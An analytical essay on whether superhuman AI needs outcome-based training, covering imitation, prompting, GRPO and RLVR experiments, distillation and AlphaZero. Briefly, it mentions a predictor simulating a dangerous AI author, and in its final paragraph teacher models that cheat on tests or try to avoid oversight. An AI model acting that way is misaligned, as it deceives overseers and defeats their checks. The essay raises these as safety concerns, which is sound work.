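Critics on LessWrong, where Yudkowsky published the post, mostly accept that the training objective has no human ceiling, but they deny that much follows for real models. One commenter sees no reason to think that existing architectures, at realistic sizes and with realistic amounts of data, could ever predict well enough for the point to matter. Another objects to Yudkowsky's claim that a language model's task is harder than being a human, because human brains also learn partly by predicting what their senses will report, and doing that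 perfectly would require understanding more or less everything. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* likewise describes people as predictors of the next piece of sense data. An objective without a ceiling has therefore already produced minds that stop at the human level. Yudkowsky replied that he had only meant to rebut the claim that a model can't become smarter than the text it imitates. His argument does rebut that claim, but it doesn't establish how capable a model would become.

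A predictor can also be more capable than its writing shows. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who plays a person so well that she reproduces their errors, and he points out that she need not be as error-prone as her character. That is true, but the model's output still contains the errors. If a model understood medicine better than every doctor whose notes it had read, its most accurate continuation of an average doctor's notes would still be an average doctor's opinion. Its extra ability would show only where predicting the text requires it, as with the list of primes, or where somebody finds a prompt that brings it out.

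Another commenter relays an objection by the AI researcher Yann LeCun that small errors accumulate when a model generates long texts. A model analysing a chess game might write that somebody captured the queen when nobody had. It would then continue from its own mistake as if a human had written it, and drift further from anything in its training data. Others replied that people make such mistakes too, and go back to fix them. Models have become much better at long pieces of work since 2023, but this doesn't settle the dispute about imitation, because developers have also given them a lot of outcome-based training.

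### Prompting for a better author

If a predictor writes as well as the author it is predicting, a user could ask it to predict a better author. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) explores this idea in detail, treating a prompt as evidence about the world. Given the first page of a document, a good predictor infers what sort of person wrote it, where and when, and continues accordingly. A user might supply a researcher's plan for a project and ask for the report from a year later. To predict that report accurately, the model would have to work out what the researcher learned during the year.

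Hubinger and colleagues tried a simple version of this on GPT-3.5, a model from OpenAI. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model produced text saying that unfortunately there is no single solution, as an article with that title probably would. When they added the name of a research organisation, ARC, and the words "Technical Report", the output said that the report presented a full solution. They don't claim that it did, and they admit that they can't tell whether the text was the model's best attempt. The example shows that a prompt can change which author the model predicts, but not that this produces better research. The model had also been fine-tuned after pretraining, which makes the result harder to interpret.

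Zhang and colleagues mention a related method from reinforcement learning, Decision Transformer, which learns to continue records of past attempts. Prompting it with a desired performance level can get it to do better than the best attempt in its training data. But the records have to show how well each attempt went, so results enter the training data directly.

Hubinger and colleagues raise serious objections to their own proposal. If no living person could plausibly do a task, an accurate model will predict that nobody does it, even if the model could do it. The user could ask for a document from 2050 instead, but the models they tried seemed to treat text with a future date as fiction written today. Hubinger and colleagues suggest training on text in date order, or labelling every document with its true date, so that a model learns to make real forecasts.

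The other objection gets stronger as AI improves. An exceptionally strong chess game was almost certainly played by exceptional humans in 1990, but by 2022 it was almost certainly played by a computer. A prompt for work far above the human level may therefore lead the model to predict an AI as the author, and that AI might have dangerous aims whether or not the predictor itself has drives. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that careful prompting might safely reach what some conceivable person or group of people could do, but not what lies beyond any conceivable human society. This is a limit on safety, and they don't prove that a predictor would lack the ability to go further. A lot of useful work would still be possible within that limit, since a large, well-organised group with decades to spend on a problem can do things that no individual can.

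### One right answer in a thousand

Imitation can therefore make a model better than each of its demonstrators, which is the weakest sense of superhuman. The chess models did this on one task, and the fact-completion models did it across many subjects. Outperforming the best human at a task also seems possible if the best people fail mainly through slips, or through mistakes that differ from person to person. But none of these experiments trained a model on the best people in a field, and the chess model's failure at 1500 suggests that voting may help less as the demonstrators improve.

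Voting is poorly suited to open-ended discovery. Suppose a thousand mathematicians work on an unsolved problem and one of them has the right idea. A faithful imitator of the group produces that idea about once in a thousand attempts. At a low temperature it never does, because the other 999 outvote the one with the right idea. Combining known facts can produce something new without this problem, but the two-fact questions are a very small step toward that.

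A user could instead sample thousands of attempts at temperature 1, but would need a way to recognise a good one, such as a proof checker. If the checker only selects an answer for the user, the model is still a pure imitator. Training the model on the attempts that passed would be rejection fine-tuning, which counts as outcome-based training.

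## Does reinforcement learning create abilities or bring out ones already there?

If a base model solves a hard problem once in a thousand attempts, it already has the ability in some form. Training on checked answers might only make it succeed reliably. A user could then get much the same result from the base model by sampling more often or more cleverly, and premise 2, that going beyond the demonstrators requires selecting by results, would need a better defence. But if the training leads to solutions that the base model would practically never have written, extra sampling can't replace the training. The experiments on this mostly use small open models and competition mathematics.

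### A single training step

The usual method in these experiments is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of RLVR. One step goes like this:

1. The model writes a group of attempts at one problem, say eight.
2. A program checks the final answers and gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The algorithm turns each reward r into an "advantage", A = (r − m) / s, where m is the group's average reward and s is its standard deviation.
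4. An update raises the probability of every token in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it in attempts with a negative one, in proportion to the advantage.
5. The updated model writes fresh attempts at the next problem.

If two of the eight attempts pass, m is 0.25 and s is about 0.43, so each pass gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. A rarer success gets a larger advantage, so a single pass among eight would get +2.65.

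GRPO and rejection fine-tuning both give every token in a passing attempt the same credit, including wrong turns, but GRPO partly corrects for this by also learning from failures. Suppose an invalid shortcut appears in half of the passing attempts and three quarters of the failing ones. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to copy the shortcut from the passing attempts, while GRPO makes the shortcut less likely on balance because it is more common among the failures.

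If all eight attempts at a problem fail, every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model then gets no signal from exactly the problems that would extend its abilities. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, about one in 125 groups of eight will contain a success, compared with about one in 125 million if it solves the problem once in a billion attempts.

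### How far a reward can move a probability

Many set-ups also penalise the model for drifting from the base model. Let p(y) be the base model's probability of writing answer y, q(y) the trained model's probability, and β the strength of the penalty. Training then tries to maximise

(average reward under q) − β × KL(q‖p)

where KL(q‖p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(q(y)/p(y)) over answers drawn from q. It is zero when the two models are identical. The best possible q is

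q*(y) = p(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, rearrange this formula into r(y) = β log(q*(y)/p(y)) + β log Z and put it into the objective. The objective becomes β log Z − β KL(q‖q*), which is largest when q equals q*.

With a reward of 1 for correct answers, 0 for wrong ones, and β = 0.1, the odds of a correct answer rise by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. This raises a 0.1% chance of a correct answer to about 96%, but a one-in-a-billion chance to only about 0.002%.

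How strict this limit is depends on β. At β = 0.04, the factor is about 72 billion, and the one-in-a-billion solution ends up with a probability near 99%. Without a penalty, the optimum puts all the probability on correct answers. In practice, the bigger obstacle is usually that the model has to write a solution before the reward can make it more likely. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu and colleagues (2025) analyse the extreme case, in which the base model gives a solution zero probability and so can never sample it. Language models give every token at least a tiny probability, so in practice the obstacle depends on how small the solution's probability is.

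The formula also treats each problem separately, whereas a model uses the same weights for every problem. Training on easy problems can therefore make the model more likely to solve a hard problem that it has never solved before.

### Evidence that the ability was already there

Much of the evidence uses pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Researchers usually generate n attempts, with n larger than k, and count the c correct ones. The estimate for one problem, as in RLHF Book's *Lecture 5*, is

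pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the chance that k randomly chosen attempts are all wrong. With one correct attempt out of four, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 50%.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue and colleagues applied this measure to base models and their RLVR-trained versions. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models caught up when both had enough attempts. During training, pass@1 rose while pass@256 fell. Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR mostly helps a model find reasoning paths it already had.

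Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found the same pattern on 120 problems from AIME, a hard American high-school math competition. With one attempt per problem, a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved 10% of them before GRPO training and 20% after. The trained model still led by more than eight percentage points with 64 attempts, but both solved about 61% with 256. The base model catches up sooner on easier problems. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning*, compared another base model with its trained version under 24 sampling methods. With up to four attempts, the base model never matched the trained one under the same method, but with sixteen it did so under 13 of the 24.

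These figures may exaggerate what the base models can do. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would get about 23% of the problems right within 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning in some of the base models' correct attempts, though, so luck is unlikely to explain everything. Pass@k also counts a problem as solved even when the user has no way to pick the right answer out of 256.

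The decline in pass@256 is slightly odd, because at the optimum above, training never lowers the chance of solving a training problem. The formula also preserves the relative probabilities of different correct solutions. So the decline must come from imperfect training or poor transfer to new problems. A likely cause is that training on small groups of attempts keeps reinforcing whichever successful approach happened to come up, until the model rarely tries anything else. In sixteen attempts at the same AIME problem, the Qwen3 base model wrote 15.6 different openings on average, and the trained model wrote 3.2.

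*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) describes a way to get better answers from a base model without training or an answer checker. The method, power sampling, raises the probability of each complete answer to a power, such as 4, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Lowering the temperature instead sharpens the probabilities one token at a time. Suppose one answer has a probability of 40%, and two others, which share a different first word, have 30% each. Lowering the temperature to 1/4 makes the shared first word more likely, because it starts with 60% of the total, and cuts the 40% answer to about 16%. Power sampling with a power of 4 raises that answer to 61%.

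Calculating this for every possible answer would be impossible, so Karan and Du approximate it. They take a draft, choose a random point, and have the model rewrite everything after it. They then keep or reject the new version based mainly on how probable each version is under the base model. After many rounds, the drafts approach the sharpened distribution. In their tests, power sampling nearly matched GRPO on competition mathematics and beat it on coding problems, which the GRPO training hadn't covered.

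If power sampling worked everywhere, it would count against premise 2, because it involves no outcome-based training. But Zhang, Lu and colleagues found that, across three models, it recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning on MATH-500, a set of easier competition problems. On AIME it brought no consistent improvement. Their limit of 8,192 tokens per answer may be part of the reason, since power sampling raised the share of AIME responses that never reached a final answer from 12% to 22%.

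In another experiment, both models read the same text, and the base model supplied each next token unless the trained model's top choice was different. At those positions, about 4% of the total, the trained model supplied the token instead. This recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered 35% alone.

| Method on the 120 AIME problems | Correct on a single attempt |
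|---|---|
| Base model, normal sampling | 10.0% |
| Base model, power sampling at selected positions | 9.8% |
| Base model, forced to pause with "Wait" at fixed cues | 4.5% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same opening, with the base model's own preferred token at disagreements | 14.7% |
| The trained model's token at every disagreement | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

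Results like this don't show that reinforcement learning changes very little, though people sometimes cite them as evidence that it does. A club player would win many more games if a grandmaster overruled one move in 25, but that wouldn't mean the club player had known those moves all along. The method requires consulting the trained model at every position. Inserting the trained model's favourite words by a fixed rule instead made the base model much worse. About three quarters of the borrowed tokens that changed the text were ordinary content words, and borrowing them nearly doubled the length of the answers. Supplying only the opening word gives better evidence that training brings out existing abilities, because the base model then writes the rest alone.

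With 256 attempts, the combination of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems, about six points more than either model alone. Only the lead over the trained model is statistically clear. Zhang, Lu and colleagues infer that the trained model's pass@k understates how useful its choices are. They don't claim that training gave the model reasoning paths the base model lacked.

These results fit Byrnes's default view in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (2026), which is that a base model already knows reasoning moves such as backtracking or checking an assumption, and RLVR mostly teaches it when to use them. He takes this from an interpretability paper and warns that it may be out of date.

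### Evidence that training builds something new

The best-known counterclaim comes from *ProRL* (2025), by Liu and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA. They trained for much longer than usual and included puzzles that base models do poorly on, because base models may already have trained on so much mathematics that they have little left to learn there. They reported that the trained model solved some tasks that the base model failed no matter how many attempts it made.

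Byrnes isn't persuaded, because the plots stop at 256 attempts and he thinks a base model could fail all of them without lacking any part of the solution. Suppose a task takes twenty correct steps in a row and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will succeed about once in 10²⁰ attempts, which is effectively never. If training raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the model completes the task 36% of the time. Byrnes says it wouldn't be reasonable to call this a new solution path.

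He may be right about the wording, but the example doesn't help anyone who hopes to skip the training. That base model wouldn't get twenty steps right in a row, however many times it was sampled. A user could check every step and resample the bad ones, but that requires a reliable way to judge each step.

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) built a small artificial world in which they could check every step, which let them avoid the argument over what abilities a base model already has. The world's rules allow a symbol to expand into a string, such as b into dff, or the string to contract back into its symbol. The researchers trained a network from scratch on chains of these single steps. Then they gave it long strings to reduce to one symbol, with a reward of 1 if the final symbol was right and the output had the correct format,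 whether or not the steps in between obeyed the rules.

The problems have five difficulty levels, and an answer can have at most 256 tokens. At level 1, the ordinary step-by-step solution fits within the limit. At higher levels it doesn't, so the network has to find a shorter one. Before reinforcement learning, the network solved 62.5% of the level 1 problems within 1,024 attempts, 19% at level 2, 6% at level 3, and none at levels 4 and 5. After reinforcement learning with GRPO, it could solve problems at the hardest levels within 16 attempts, even though the training used only levels 1 to 3.

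It did this by learning shortcuts that combined steps. If "ae" contracts to "c" and "bc" contracts to "a", the network could learn to contract "bae" straight to "a". The original training data contained none of these shortcuts. They became more common after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered single steps by about 12,500. The network also learned to make independent contractions at the same time, and it reused what it had discovered on new problems.

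Rejection fine-tuning improved the model faster than GRPO at first, but the gains then levelled off. The model trained this way tried a lot of shortcuts, but many of them broke the rules, and it kept copying faulty steps that happened to appear in successful answers. GRPO made those steps rarer because they were common in failed answers. Training on successes alone was therefore a poor substitute for comparing them with failures. Both methods are outcome-based, though, so this difference is not evidence that imitating outside demonstrators would fail.

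The two hardest levels contained only 32 problems, and they were hard because of the length limit. With a longer limit, the base model might have solved some of them the slow way. The shortcuts are also combinations of rules the network already knew. The result is still much stronger evidence that reinforcement learning creates abilities than a better score on a mathematics test would be, because the researchers knew exactly what the training data contained. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained a four-billion-parameter language model to simplify logic circuits. After training, the model found valid short solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before. Some of its shortcuts also carried over to a type of problem whose shortcut the training had never required.

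Cai and colleagues tried to train models on problems that normal GRPO can't learn from. They gave each model 256 attempts per problem, then chose ten problems that it solved only after many attempts and ten that it hadn't solved. A teacher supplied worked reasoning for those twenty. The model trained briefly to imitate these examples and then went through GRPO. They ran the whole cycle three times. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas normal RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points.

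Reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain the gain, since the teacher provided reasoning that the model had rarely or never found, and small curated sets of reasoning traces can have large effects by themselves. But the result shows that normal RLVR's failure to raise pass@256 isn't a fixed property of the base model.

### Why the results differ

Studies disagree partly because they give the base model different numbers of attempts. Researchers who stop at 16 attempts will often conclude that the base model lacks an ability that would have appeared at 256. Sampling can't show that a solution has zero probability, so "the base model can't do this" always means that it can't within some number of attempts.

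Tasks also differ in what the base model has already seen. Pretraining includes a lot of mathematics, so a base model may occasionally produce complete solutions to competition problems, and GRPO can strengthen them. In the artificial world, the network knew each rule but had never seen the shortcuts. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) proposes separately measuring, before training, how often a model produces a complete solution and how well it carries out the individual steps. If it does both well, reinforcement learning amplifies what is there. If it knows the steps but rarely combines them, reinforcement learning may teach the combination. If it doesn't know the steps, the developer probably has to teach them some other way first.

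In Qu's experiments with three small language models, some models carried out every step reliably but still failed to improve under reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution that the reward could strengthen. A modest number of worked examples that combined the steps was enough for them to start learning. Learning was easier for the network in the artificial world, which could practise on problems it already solved and apply the shortcuts to harder ones.

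Training length matters for the same reason. If Abdulsalam and colleagues had stopped after a few thousand iterations, they would have seen the network improve at single steps but almost none of the shortcuts that appeared later. Rejection fine-tuning would have looked like the better method.

The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the earlier training stages. In *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), Bansal and colleagues pretrained a one-billion-parameter model and applied reinforcement learning to copies saved during pretraining. When supervised fine-tuning came first, reinforcement learning tended to narrow the range of solutions, as Yue and colleagues had found. When they applied it directly to the saved copies, both pass@1 and success over many attempts could improve, according to Qu's summary of the results.

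The evidence therefore supports part of premise 2. Outcome-based training can combine known steps into procedures that the base model almost never produces, and much of the work beyond the best humans might consist of longer or more reliable combinations of known steps. But when a necessary idea is missing, GRPO has nothing to strengthen. This is a problem both for people who expect imitation to reach superhuman ability and for people who expect today's RLVR to do so. AlphaGo Zero didn't face this problem because every game it played against itself had a winner, whereas attempts at a hard proof may all fail.

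### How much of the work does pretraining do?

Byrnes estimates that imitation supplies almost all of a language model's ability and RLVR only a little. He counts in bits, where one bit is a doubling of the probability of success. In his latest made-up example, imitation contributes 322 bits and brings the chance of completing a task to 0.1%. Reinforcement learning then adds another 10 bits, which raises the chance to 90%. In the same units, pretraining supplies about 156 of 164 bits in his earlier example.

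The number of bits credited to pretraining depends mostly on how long the answer is. A random network choosing among 100,000 tokens has a 10⁻⁵ chance of getting any given token right, so its chance of writing one particular 1,000-token proof is 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰. Suppose pretraining raised this to one in a billion and reinforcement learning then raised it to 90%. Pretraining would be credited with about 16,600 bits and reinforcement learning with only 30, even though the model would practically never have found the proof without those 30. Nearly any long answer would give a similarly lopsided result. The count shows that reinforcement learning depends heavily on pretraining, which hardly anyone disputes, but not which stage supplied the hard part.

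Byrnes offers other evidence that RLVR has not totally transformed models. The reward for a correct final answer doesn't require readable reasoning, so he would expect heavy RLVR to push a model's written reasoning towards gibberish, but it is still mostly readable. Developers also keep buying data for models to imitate. A commenter objects that a mathematician can have a strange new insight and still write it down in ordinary words. Byrnes answers that readable reasoning is compatible with some new abilities, but not with a total transformation. He notes that mathematicians with the right background could quickly understand a language model's recent result on the unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry, using concepts they already had. He considers it an open question whether RLVR could master a field arbitrarily far from human thought.

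Information theory supports the same conclusion. Every token provides a signal in pretraining, but in reinforcement learning a model may write a very long answer and learn only whether it passed. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that models of the o1 era, OpenAI's first generation of reasoning models, gained less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. The post *bits per sample*, on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, adds that a pass-or-fail result usually provides less than one bit. If a model passes once in a thousand attempts, failure is expected, so the average result provides only about 0.01 bits. Byrnes reckons that RLVR could take half of all training compute and still supply only 0.01% of the information.

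Beren Millidge was puzzled by such arguments, because in practice reinforcement learning can produce large gains within a few hundred steps. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (Millidge, 2026) suggests that nearly all the bits from pretraining are irrelevant to the task, such as those about the exact wording of a sentence, while the few from reinforcement learning all concern success. This would also explain why reinforcement learning needs a strong base model, since it can make a small, precise change but receives far too little information to teach a model English. Millidge calls the account speculative, but it fits the token-replacement results well.

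The share of compute that developers spend on reinforcement learning is also uncertain. Byrnes gives about 20%, a figure he took from a commenter who had asked an AI model to estimate it from public models and hints about private ones. He had earlier recalled a figure above 50%, from a source he could no longer remember and didn't trust.

Another commenter asked why companies would devote even 20% to something so inefficient. One reply is that pretraining has strongly diminishing returns. By the commenter's rough formula, ten times more pretraining compute removes only about 11% of the remaining reducible prediction error, so using some of that compute to get a few well-targeted bits of information can be more useful. Byrnes agrees that the change matters a lot in practice, and says companies would happily get it through imitation if they could. Imitating another model that already has the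 ability works, but it doesn't advance the state of the art.

Whether reinforcement learning is necessary or merely convenient depends on how often the base model already succeeds and whether anyone can check its answers. With a proof checker, a user can find a proof that the model produces once in a thousand attempts just by sampling. If the model succeeds once in a billion attempts, and each attempt takes 10,000 tokens, the user would need about ten trillion tokens to prove a single theorem. Without a checker, as with a research plan or a business decision, even a one-in-a-thousand success is hard to identify.

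## Can distillation pass on the ability without the outcome-based training?

A base model that would almost never solve a problem can learn to solve it by copying a teacher model that does. The student receives no reward, so it gains the ability without outcome-based training of its own. Whether this counts against the claim that superhuman AI requires outcome-based training depends on how the teacher got the ability, and any safety benefit depends on what else the student learns from the teacher.

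### What the student learns to match

The simplest kind of distillation treats the teacher's text like any other text. The teacher writes an answer of N tokens to a prompt x, and training minimises

L = −(1/N) Σ log S(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

where S is the student's probability for each token yₙ, given the prompt and the tokens before it. This is the pretraining objective with a machine as the author.

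A student can learn more from each token if it also gets the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gives "therefore" 60% and "so" 35%, its text shows only the word it happened to write. With the teacher's probabilities T and the student's probabilities S, training can minimise KL(T‖S) over the whole vocabulary at each position. Reinforcement learning uses the same kind of divergence as a drift penalty.

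In both cases the student trains only on text it didn't write, so it gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. In *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023), the student writes the answers and the teacher supplies its probabilities at every position. If the student writes a wrong line of algebra, it learns what the teacher would write next. In tests on small models, this improved the students 2.1 times as much as the usual methods did on summarisation, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on arithmetic.

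Developers can also reverse the divergence and minimise KL(S‖T). Suppose the student gives 10% to a token that the teacher gives 0.1%. That token adds 0.1 × ln(100), about 0.46, to the reversed divergence and almost nothing to the original one. The reversed form therefore mainly teaches the student to avoid what the teacher wouldn't write, which tends to make its answers better but less varied. Agarwal and colleagues found that the best divergence to use depends on the task.

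On-policy distillation looks a lot like reinforcement learning, and some developers run it with the same code. They replace the advantage with log(T/S), where T and S are the probabilities the teacher and student give to the token the student wrote. A token with a probability of 5% under the student and 20% under the teacher gets ln 4, or about +1.39. Unlike GRPO, this gives each token its own score, even in a failed attempt. But it is still imitation, because the score measures agreement with the teacher, and a token that repeats the teacher's mistake also scores well.

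### Copying a reasoning model

The best-known comparison of distillation with reinforcement learning is in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its R1 model partly with GRPO on checked answers. It then used R1 to generate 800,000 samples and fine-tuned smaller models on them, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. DeepSeek also took the base model for one of these, Qwen2.5-32B, and trained it with reinforcement learning instead, for over 10,000 steps. The table gives the percentage of problems each model got right on a single attempt.

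| Model | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | MATH-500 (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B after reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B after distillation from R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The distilled model did better on all four tests, but both models depended on outcome-based training, so the tests don't compare it with imitation alone. The distilled model copied the outputs of a larger, 671-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning, while the other model, with 32 billion parameters, was trained with reinforcement learning directly. DeepSeek concludes that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

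The training recipe even affects whether a distilled model scores higher or lower than one trained with reinforcement learning. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the distilled Qwen model with DAPO-Qwen2.5-32B, which was trained from the same base with a later reinforcement learning method. The DAPO model averaged 93.6% on three sets of mathematics problems, and the distilled model averaged 91.4%. A third model, trained with reinforcement learning on questions that were probably too easy, averaged 85.1%.

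Two other projects from 2025, s1 and LIMO, made large gains in competition mathematics by each fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on roughly a thousand worked solutions or fewer. The reasoning traces for s1 came from Gemini Flash Thinking, a Google reasoning model, and LIMO's sources included R1. People sometimes cite these projects as evidence that a model needs hardly any further training to reason well. The small datasets do suggest that the base model already had most of the necessary abilities, but they don't show that anyone could have written the traces without a reasoning model to copy from.

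By 2026, on-policy distillation had become a main stage in making some large models. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek "entirely replaced" the mixed reinforcement learning stage of its previous pipeline with it. The company first makes specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, and then trains a single student to minimise

Σ wᵢ KL(S‖Tᵢ)

on text the student writes, where Tᵢ is specialist i and wᵢ is its weight. There are more than ten teachers. Somebody who looked only at this last stage could conclude that DeepSeek had made a frontier model by imitation. But each specialist had gone through fine-tuning and then GRPO.

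*MOPD* (2026) describes a similar pipeline for MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion parameters. The student matched or exceeded the relevant teacher on most benchmarks, a better result than the R1 students achieved, though matching several specialists at once mostly broadens what a model can do.

In all of these pipelines whose details are public, the ability first appeared in a model trained on outcomes. Distillation moves the requirement for outcome-based training from the student to the teacher. A company could use one outcome-trained teacher to make any number of students, and a rival could copy that teacher, but the next advance would need a better one. The claim that superhuman AI requires outcome-based training is false only if teachers can improve in some other way.

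### Learning chess from an engine

In chess, the teacher can be an engine that didn't start as a language model. A classical engine tries each of its moves, each reply, and so on to some depth, then scores the resulting positions with an evaluation function. It works backwards from those scores, assuming that each side picks its best option, and skips lines that can't affect the choice. Stockfish, the strongest engine, works this way. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) notes that Stockfish's evaluation functions were traditionally handcrafted and that its developers have more recently added a neural network.

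*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), by Ruoss and colleagues, trained a network of 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish 16's evaluation of every legal move in positions from 10 million online games. The 15 billion evaluations would have taken a single processor 8,864 days to produce, at about a twentieth of a second per move. To play, the network scores each legal move and picks the one with the highest score, without looking ahead.

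The network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level but doesn't prove that it could beat the best human. *Stop Regressing* (2024) kept the same set-up but changed how the network represents the evaluations. On chess puzzles, this closed the gap to a version of AlphaZero that runs 400 search simulations. However, *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) describes perfect distillation of Stockfish's search as still beyond reach.

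So a pure imitator can play extremely well if its teacher isn't human. Whether the teacher needed outcome-based training is harder to say. Stockfish 16 is a messy example because it includes a neural network and its developers test changes by playing large numbers of games. A clearer example is IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997 using search and a largely handwritten evaluation function, without a network that had been rewarded for winning. Superhuman chess is therefore possible with very little outcome-based training, and distillation could put much of that skill into a network that doesn't search.

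The chess engine still selects moves by their consequences while planning, which Byrnes counts as consequentialism. The example is therefore stronger evidence against the claim that superhuman AI requires outcome-based training than against his argument. The engine's search also depends on the exact rules of chess, which have no equivalent in most of science or business.

### Is AlphaZero's loop outcome-based?

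AlphaZero combines search and imitation in a loop.

1. The network assigns each move a in a position a probability p(a), and estimates the result of the game as v.
2. A search explores possible continuations with the network's help and produces a better set of move probabilities, π(a).
3. The program chooses its moves from π until the game ends with a result z.
4. Training moves p towards π and v towards z.

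Apart from a term that keeps the weights small, the loss for one position is

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

The second part is distillation. If the network gives a tempting capture a probability of 60% and the search finds that the capture loses a rook two moves later, π might give it only 10%, and the network learns to imitate π. The next round of search then starts from a better network. Much of the skill ends up in the network. The network studied in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) plays at grandmaster level without search. It comes from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program trained by AlphaZero's method.

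The whole loop is outcome-based because the first part of the loss trains v, the network's estimate of a position's value, to predict z, the result of the game. The search uses v to judge positions. Without z, v would be untrained, and the search could correct it only with the endings it happened to reach. The network would then learn to imitate a weak search.

A developer could replace v with a fixed, handwritten evaluation and keep the rest of AlphaZero's training loop. The network would then learn to predict the moves the search prefers, without using data on who won the games. This is a borderline case of training without outcomes, since the search can still find a checkmate, which is an outcome even if it occurs only in simulation. The network would probably stop improving once deeper search with the same evaluation stopped helping. AlphaZero avoids that limit because its evaluation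 improves along with its play.

DeepSeek tried to build a similar loop for language and failed. A text has far more possible continuations than a chess game, so the researchers had to limit how widely the search could branch, and the search got stuck on mediocre solutions. They also struggled to train a network to judge unfinished answers, so the search had no reliable way to tell which ones were promising. DeepSeek adds that this doesn't prove the approach can't work.

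### Giving the teacher more time

A developer can also use a language model as its own teacher, by having it answer each question many times and then training it to give the most common answer on the first attempt. This requires no answer key, so it selects for agreement among the model's answers and not for correctness.

On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, R1 got 79.8% right on a single attempt and 86.7%, or 26 problems, by majority vote. If training could make a single attempt as accurate as the vote, the student would gain about seven percentage points. A second round could then add very little on these problems, because even with 64 attempts R1 found the right answer at least once for only 27 of them (90%), one more than the vote got right. The gain also depends on how good the model already is. Voting over 64 attempts raised GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

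Longer reasoning might allow more improvement than voting, since a model can build on earlier steps and correct them. But R1 got its long chains of reasoning from reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek's researchers say such reasoning patterns would have remained largely unexplored without it.

### Amplifying a person

Paul Christiano's iterated distillation and amplification is the most ambitious proposal for improving a teacher without rewarding results. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) build answers to hard problems by combining answers to easier ones. They compare the method to expert iteration, the family of search-and-imitation loops that includes AlphaZero, but their method has no external reward function.

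*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes the version closest to pure imitation. A model M is repeatedly trained to imitate Amp(M), which is a person answering a question with access to M. Suppose M₀ imitates a person working alone. The person then answers a harder question by asking M₀ ten smaller ones, and M₁ learns to produce the final answer directly. After three rounds, M₃ stands in for 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 pieces of human work. No individual could do that much work on one question, and the training used no rewards for outcomes.

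Errors could ruin this, because if all 1,111 pieces have to be right and each is right 99.9% of the time, the final answer is right only about a third of the time. The person may notice some mistakes, but the surest way to catch them is often to run the code or do the experiment. If the developer then trains only on the answers that passed, the training depends on outcomes again.

Some problems may also be hard to split up. Byrnes imagines a relay of people who each get an hour and everybody else's notes, and who never invent linear algebra. His objection applies to this scheme too. Christiano and colleagues showed that their method could efficiently learn complex behaviours in algorithmic environments, but problems there have a known structure, and inventing a field of mathematics is much harder. The scheme is a serious candidate for producing superhuman ability without outcome-based training,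 but there is little evidence that it would work at that level.

### Do dispositions travel with the skill?

Even if every good teacher model needs outcome-based training, distillation could help with safety if the student learned the teacher's skill without its drives. A developer can read the teacher's answers before training the student on them and delete any in which the teacher cheats on a test or tries to avoid oversight. Direct reinforcement learning has no equivalent step, because the reward acts on whatever the model did.

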